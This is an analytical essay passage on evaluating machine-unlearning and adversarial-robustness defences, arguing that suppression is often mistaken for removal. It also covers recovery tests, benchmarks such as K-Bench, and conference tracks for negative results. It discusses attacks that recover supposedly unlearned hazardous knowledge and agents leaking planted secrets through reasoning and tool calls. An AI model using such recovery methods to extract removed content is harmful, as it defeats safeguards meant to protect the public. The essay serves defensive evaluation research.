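Developers can follow a rule without knowing about the failures that led to it, which helps the rule last but also makes it easy to follow only in form. In 2020, researchers circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences whose designers had attempted adaptive evaluations, which test a defence against attacks designed specifically to defeat it. The researchers chose these defences partly for teaching purposes, so the result is not a failure rate, but it shows that many developers had accepted the rule without managing to carry it out.

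Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) write in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that later evaluations showed most new defences without proofs to be flawed, often using standard tests that already existed when the defences were published. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) write in *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that many evaluations of defences still lack rigour. These are judgements by researchers in the field rather than a count of how many new defences come with a sound test. Two of the researchers, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, have spent years breaking defences.

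The norm has reached unlearning research, partly through such people. Deeb and Roger took their recommendations from the 2019 guide. Rando and colleagues treat unlearning as one of six case studies, alongside models designed to resist harmful fine-tuning. Stephen Casper co-wrote Schwinn's paper on robustness, the *Deep Ignorance* paper on filtering experiments, and a survey of unlearning. Such researchers know how tests go wrong in practice, which is hard to learn from a published rule, and a field that depends on a few of them can lose that knowledge when they move to other work.

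Tests designed for image models do not transfer easily to language models. An attack that can change an image without limit has to succeed, so if it fails, the tester knows to look for a mistake. Schwinn and colleagues explain that automated attacks on language models often fail even when the model has no defence, so a failed attack is little evidence that a defence is strong. Rando and colleagues add that testers have many more settings to get wrong when they may also retrain the model. Unlearning researchers need a different check, and Deeb and Roger's experiment with hidden birthdays provides one. Before relying on a recovery test that finds nothing, a tester can run it on a model known to contain the facts.

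### What surveys keep

By 2026, readers of unlearning surveys were likely to encounter the distinction between suppression and removal. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* asks in its abstract whether current methods achieve suppression or removal. Shankar and colleagues conclude that the main benchmarks measure suppression well but cannot certify removal against someone who tries to recover the content. They also report that most published evaluations assume a tester who can only send prompts. They consider this assumption too weak for hazardous knowledge, where they see true forgetting as the minimum meaningful defence.

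*Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) lists five dimensions for judging an unlearning method, including whether the knowledge is difficult to relearn and whether the method withstands attempts to infer or reconstruct the training data. It calls for adversarial evaluation because concentrating on a few measures can hide other failures. But the reason for measuring relearning time has survived less well than the measure itself. The paper mentions the early work on relearning time under efficiency and resources, with the remark that it gives insight into the depth of unlearning.

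A survey can also obscure the claim that a negative result refuted. *SoK* sorts methods by their designers' aim and places RMU among those intended to suppress. This reasonably describes how RMU works, but its designers, Li and colleagues, had aimed for removal. A reader who learns about RMU from the survey could conclude that nobody had claimed removal, in which case Deeb and Roger's experiment would not have refuted any claim.

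Search methods also limit which findings a survey can connect. Shankar and colleagues searched four databases for papers from 2023 onwards that mentioned both large language models and unlearning. They also did some searching by hand and excluded work unrelated to language models. These rules are sensible for a survey of that subject, but they exclude all the work from 2018 and 2019 on word embeddings, tweets and photographs. A survey of this kind can therefore preserve the finding within unlearning research but is unlikely to connect it with the earlier cases.

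### What benchmarks require

Benchmarks affect practice more directly than surveys do, because a developer with a new method has to report a score. A good benchmark can get developers to run a test even if they don't know its history. But a benchmark can also keep a weak measure in use for years.

TOFU, MUSE and WMDP are the dominant benchmarks in unlearning research. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) object in *K-Bench* that all three observe only one kind of output. None requires the tester to retrain the unlearned model and check what removed information returns. OpenUnlearning, a toolkit that combines the three, does at least evaluate whether its measures are faithful and robust.

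*K-Bench* is a broader recovery test for AI agents, models that can call tools and search stored records. Yu and colleagues plant an invented secret, such as someone's date of birth, in the model's weights, its prompt or the records it searches. They then check six places for the secret, including the agent's written reasoning, tool calls, tool results and final answer. They count the secret as leaked if it appears in any of them.

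When secrets were in the prompt or the stored records, the agents leaked them on 22 to 86 percent of queries, but tests in the style of TOFU and MUSE detected no leak. This is a serious warning for a company that certifies a whole product based on such a test. It is weaker evidence against unlearning, because changing a model's weights cannot delete a record from a database the model searches.

Yu and colleagues tested twenty published methods on secrets stored in a model's weights and found none that demonstrably removed them. Some left the secrets easy to obtain, some ruined the agent, and others did not match a retrained model. Only a method that corrupts the model's input made the agent withhold the secrets and still work normally. Such methods leave the weights unchanged, so this one could not have removed the secrets.

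*K-Bench* could reward suppression because the tester sees everything the agent writes but has no access to the agent's weights or internal representations. The test is demanding for this lowest level of access, and it improves on older benchmarks that read only the answer, but it still does not include relearning. Surveys now recommend recovery tests for unlearning, but the benchmarks developers use most often do not require one.

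### Venues and publication bias

Schaeffer and colleagues proposed that NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the main machine learning conferences, each create a track for refutations and critiques. Reviewers would judge whether a critique was rigorous, substantive and constructive, and whether the criticised work was influential. The researchers whose work was criticised could take part in the review, and the conference would link an accepted critique to the original paper.

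They chose the name deliberately, because a track for reproducibility might miss results that are reproducible and technically correct but lead people to the wrong conclusion. Suppression mistaken for removal is largely a problem of this kind. Anyone who repeats the 2016 edit of word embeddings will find that it sets the gender direction to zero, as Bolukbasi and colleagues reported.

Schaeffer and colleagues' evidence that conferences discourage critiques consists mostly of individual cases, and they acknowledge relying partly on anecdotes because peer-reviewed evidence about such critiques is scarce. One researcher found that a new training method had beaten a badly tuned competitor, but described this only on Twitter because he thought the field would not value a paper about it. Another sent a critique to the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which invites reproducibility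 studies, and still had to push back hard against indifferent reviewers. They also cite a paper that won an award for showing that several years of apparent progress in reinforcement learning were doubtful. These cases show that some researchers have been put off, but not how often, because measuring publication bias requires knowing how many negative results researchers obtained and never wrote up.

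Their proposal appeared in the position paper track of NeurIPS 2025. The following year, NeurIPS opened two routes that cover part of what they had asked for. One is the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC), which Joelle Pineau had started at ICLR 2018. NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026* announces that the challenge has become an official track, and says that negative results are as valuable as confirmations. The challenge had already begun publishing through TMLR in 2023 and held its own conference at Princeton in 2025.

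NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes the new track as an experiment and sets limits on it. TMLR must accept a paper first, and the paper does not enter the NeurIPS proceedings. Submissions may examine claims published in leading conferences and journals from 2025 onwards, which excludes new tests of the 2016 word embeddings or of RMU. NeurIPS scheduled the announcement of accepted papers for October 7, 2026, and their presentation for December, so nobody can yet judge the track's effect.

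The other route is the Evaluations and Datasets track, previously limited mostly to datasets and benchmarks. For 2026, NeurIPS invited negative results, critical analyses, and attempts to reproduce or stress-test earlier evaluations. Authors do not have to introduce a new model or beat an old one, and accepted papers appear in the proceedings. A paper showing that a popular benchmark wrongly counts refusal as forgetting would fit this description well, though one showing only that a single unlearning method fails might not fit.

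Smaller venues have also tried to correct the record. At ICML and NeurIPS in 2020, ML Retrospectives invited researchers to correct mistakes in their own earlier papers. Software engineering has gone further by asking developers of working methods to describe their earlier failed attempts. ICPC's *Call for Papers*, for a 2026 conference on how people understand programs, includes this request in a track for replications and negative results. ISSRE's *Call for Papers* introduces the same kind of track and says that it has been very well received elsewhere, though organisers of a new track have a reason to promote it. Developers of unlearning methods must also have many failed attempts that would save others time, but a paper that reports only the final version leaves them out.

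### Negative results about a class of methods

Researchers can easily set aside a result about one method when the next method works differently. Athalye and colleagues avoided this by naming the mechanism that seven defences shared and describing how to recognise it. Unlearning researchers could similarly state that a failed probe is poor evidence of removal for any method that, like RMU, scrambles the representations at one layer. Developers of a new method could then check whether their method belongs to this class.

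Such a statement requires more work than reporting a single failure, because someone has to test several methods and explain what they have in common. Missing code can add to the work. In the 2017 study, the researchers had to rebuild seven of the ten detection methods before testing them, because they could not get the code even after contacting the developers. Companies may also update commercial language models without saying so, and Rando and colleagues note that outsiders then cannot confirm whether an earlier result still holds.

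### A recovery test for every claim of removal

A stricter proposal would require an independent recovery test for any claim of removal. This would have caught several of the errors in the six cases, and developers who claim only suppression would not have to do anything extra.

A developer who claims to have removed content from a model would first have to say what removal means. Schaeffer and colleagues quote a complaint by Carlini about InstaHide, a method for hiding private training data. Its developers called it private without defining privacy, so nobody could show that they were wrong. A claim of removal can't be shown wrong either, unless the developer states what access an attacker has and which model without the content serves as the reference.

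The test would also have to keep changing. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation for language models, warns that training against known attacks can overfit a model to them. It distinguishes between testing a defence with attacks withheld from the developer, which shows whether the defence generalises, and designing new attacks after seeing the defence. If a conference required one fixed relearning test, developers would soon optimise for it, and its score would become as unreliable as the measures it was meant to check. An independent tester therefore needs some freedom to choose the test.

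Testers also make mistakes. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) reports an attack on a published defence for image classifiers. The researchers later found errors in their experiments and had to revise their claims. They recommend saving the altered pictures and using a separate program to score them against the original defence. For unlearning, the equivalent would be to publish the retrained model and let somebody else score it. Giving the developer a right of reply, as Schaeffer and colleagues propose, would also help.

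Even a sound test can only disprove removal. Athalye and colleagues point out that one successful attack refutes a defence, whereas its developer has to show that no attack can succeed. A conference could reasonably require a recovery test before a paper uses the word "removal", but a paper whose method passes should claim only that it withstood that test at that level of access.

### Reviews across fields

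A review that covered fairness, privacy and safety together could preserve findings that the separate surveys leave out. Because the fields use different words for recovered content, its compilers would have to search by type of test as well as by method name. They would also need to record which conclusions depend on conditions specific to one field, since recommending the usual test for word embeddings to people who release language models, for example, would introduce a new mistake.

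Such reviews take time and go out of date, so recovery tests are a more immediate remedy. Linking each critique to the paper it criticises would take less work. The links would help most within a field, because a researcher who never opens the original paper will not see them.

### The cost of a broad negative claim

Researchers who draw too broad a lesson from past failures can abandon an idea that would have worked. In research on adversarial examples, one of the better defences is to train a classifier on the altered pictures. (This is also called adversarial training, but it is a different technique from censoring.) *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* says that the standard version of this defence revived ideas researchers had tried before and wrongly dismissed. When Athalye and colleagues attacked this version in 2018, it still classified 47 percent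 of the altered pictures correctly, and they did not dispute its developers' claims. Six of the seven flawed defences fell below 10 percent, though not all were tested on the same pictures.

Linear erasure is a similar case. Gonen and Goldberg's 2019 results were evidence against one choice of direction to delete from word embeddings. A reader could easily have concluded that deleting any direction only hides gender, and a general rule against projection would have discouraged the work that led to *LEACE* and its proof for linear classifiers.

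The 2018 study of defences by Athalye and colleagues was broad but avoided this mistake. They defined the class of defences by a flaw they could demonstrate, identified two defences that did not have it, and excluded those that came with a proof. Researchers can state a negative result about debiasing or unlearning as generally as the evidence allows if they name the mechanism that failed, the test that exposed the failure and the access the test required.
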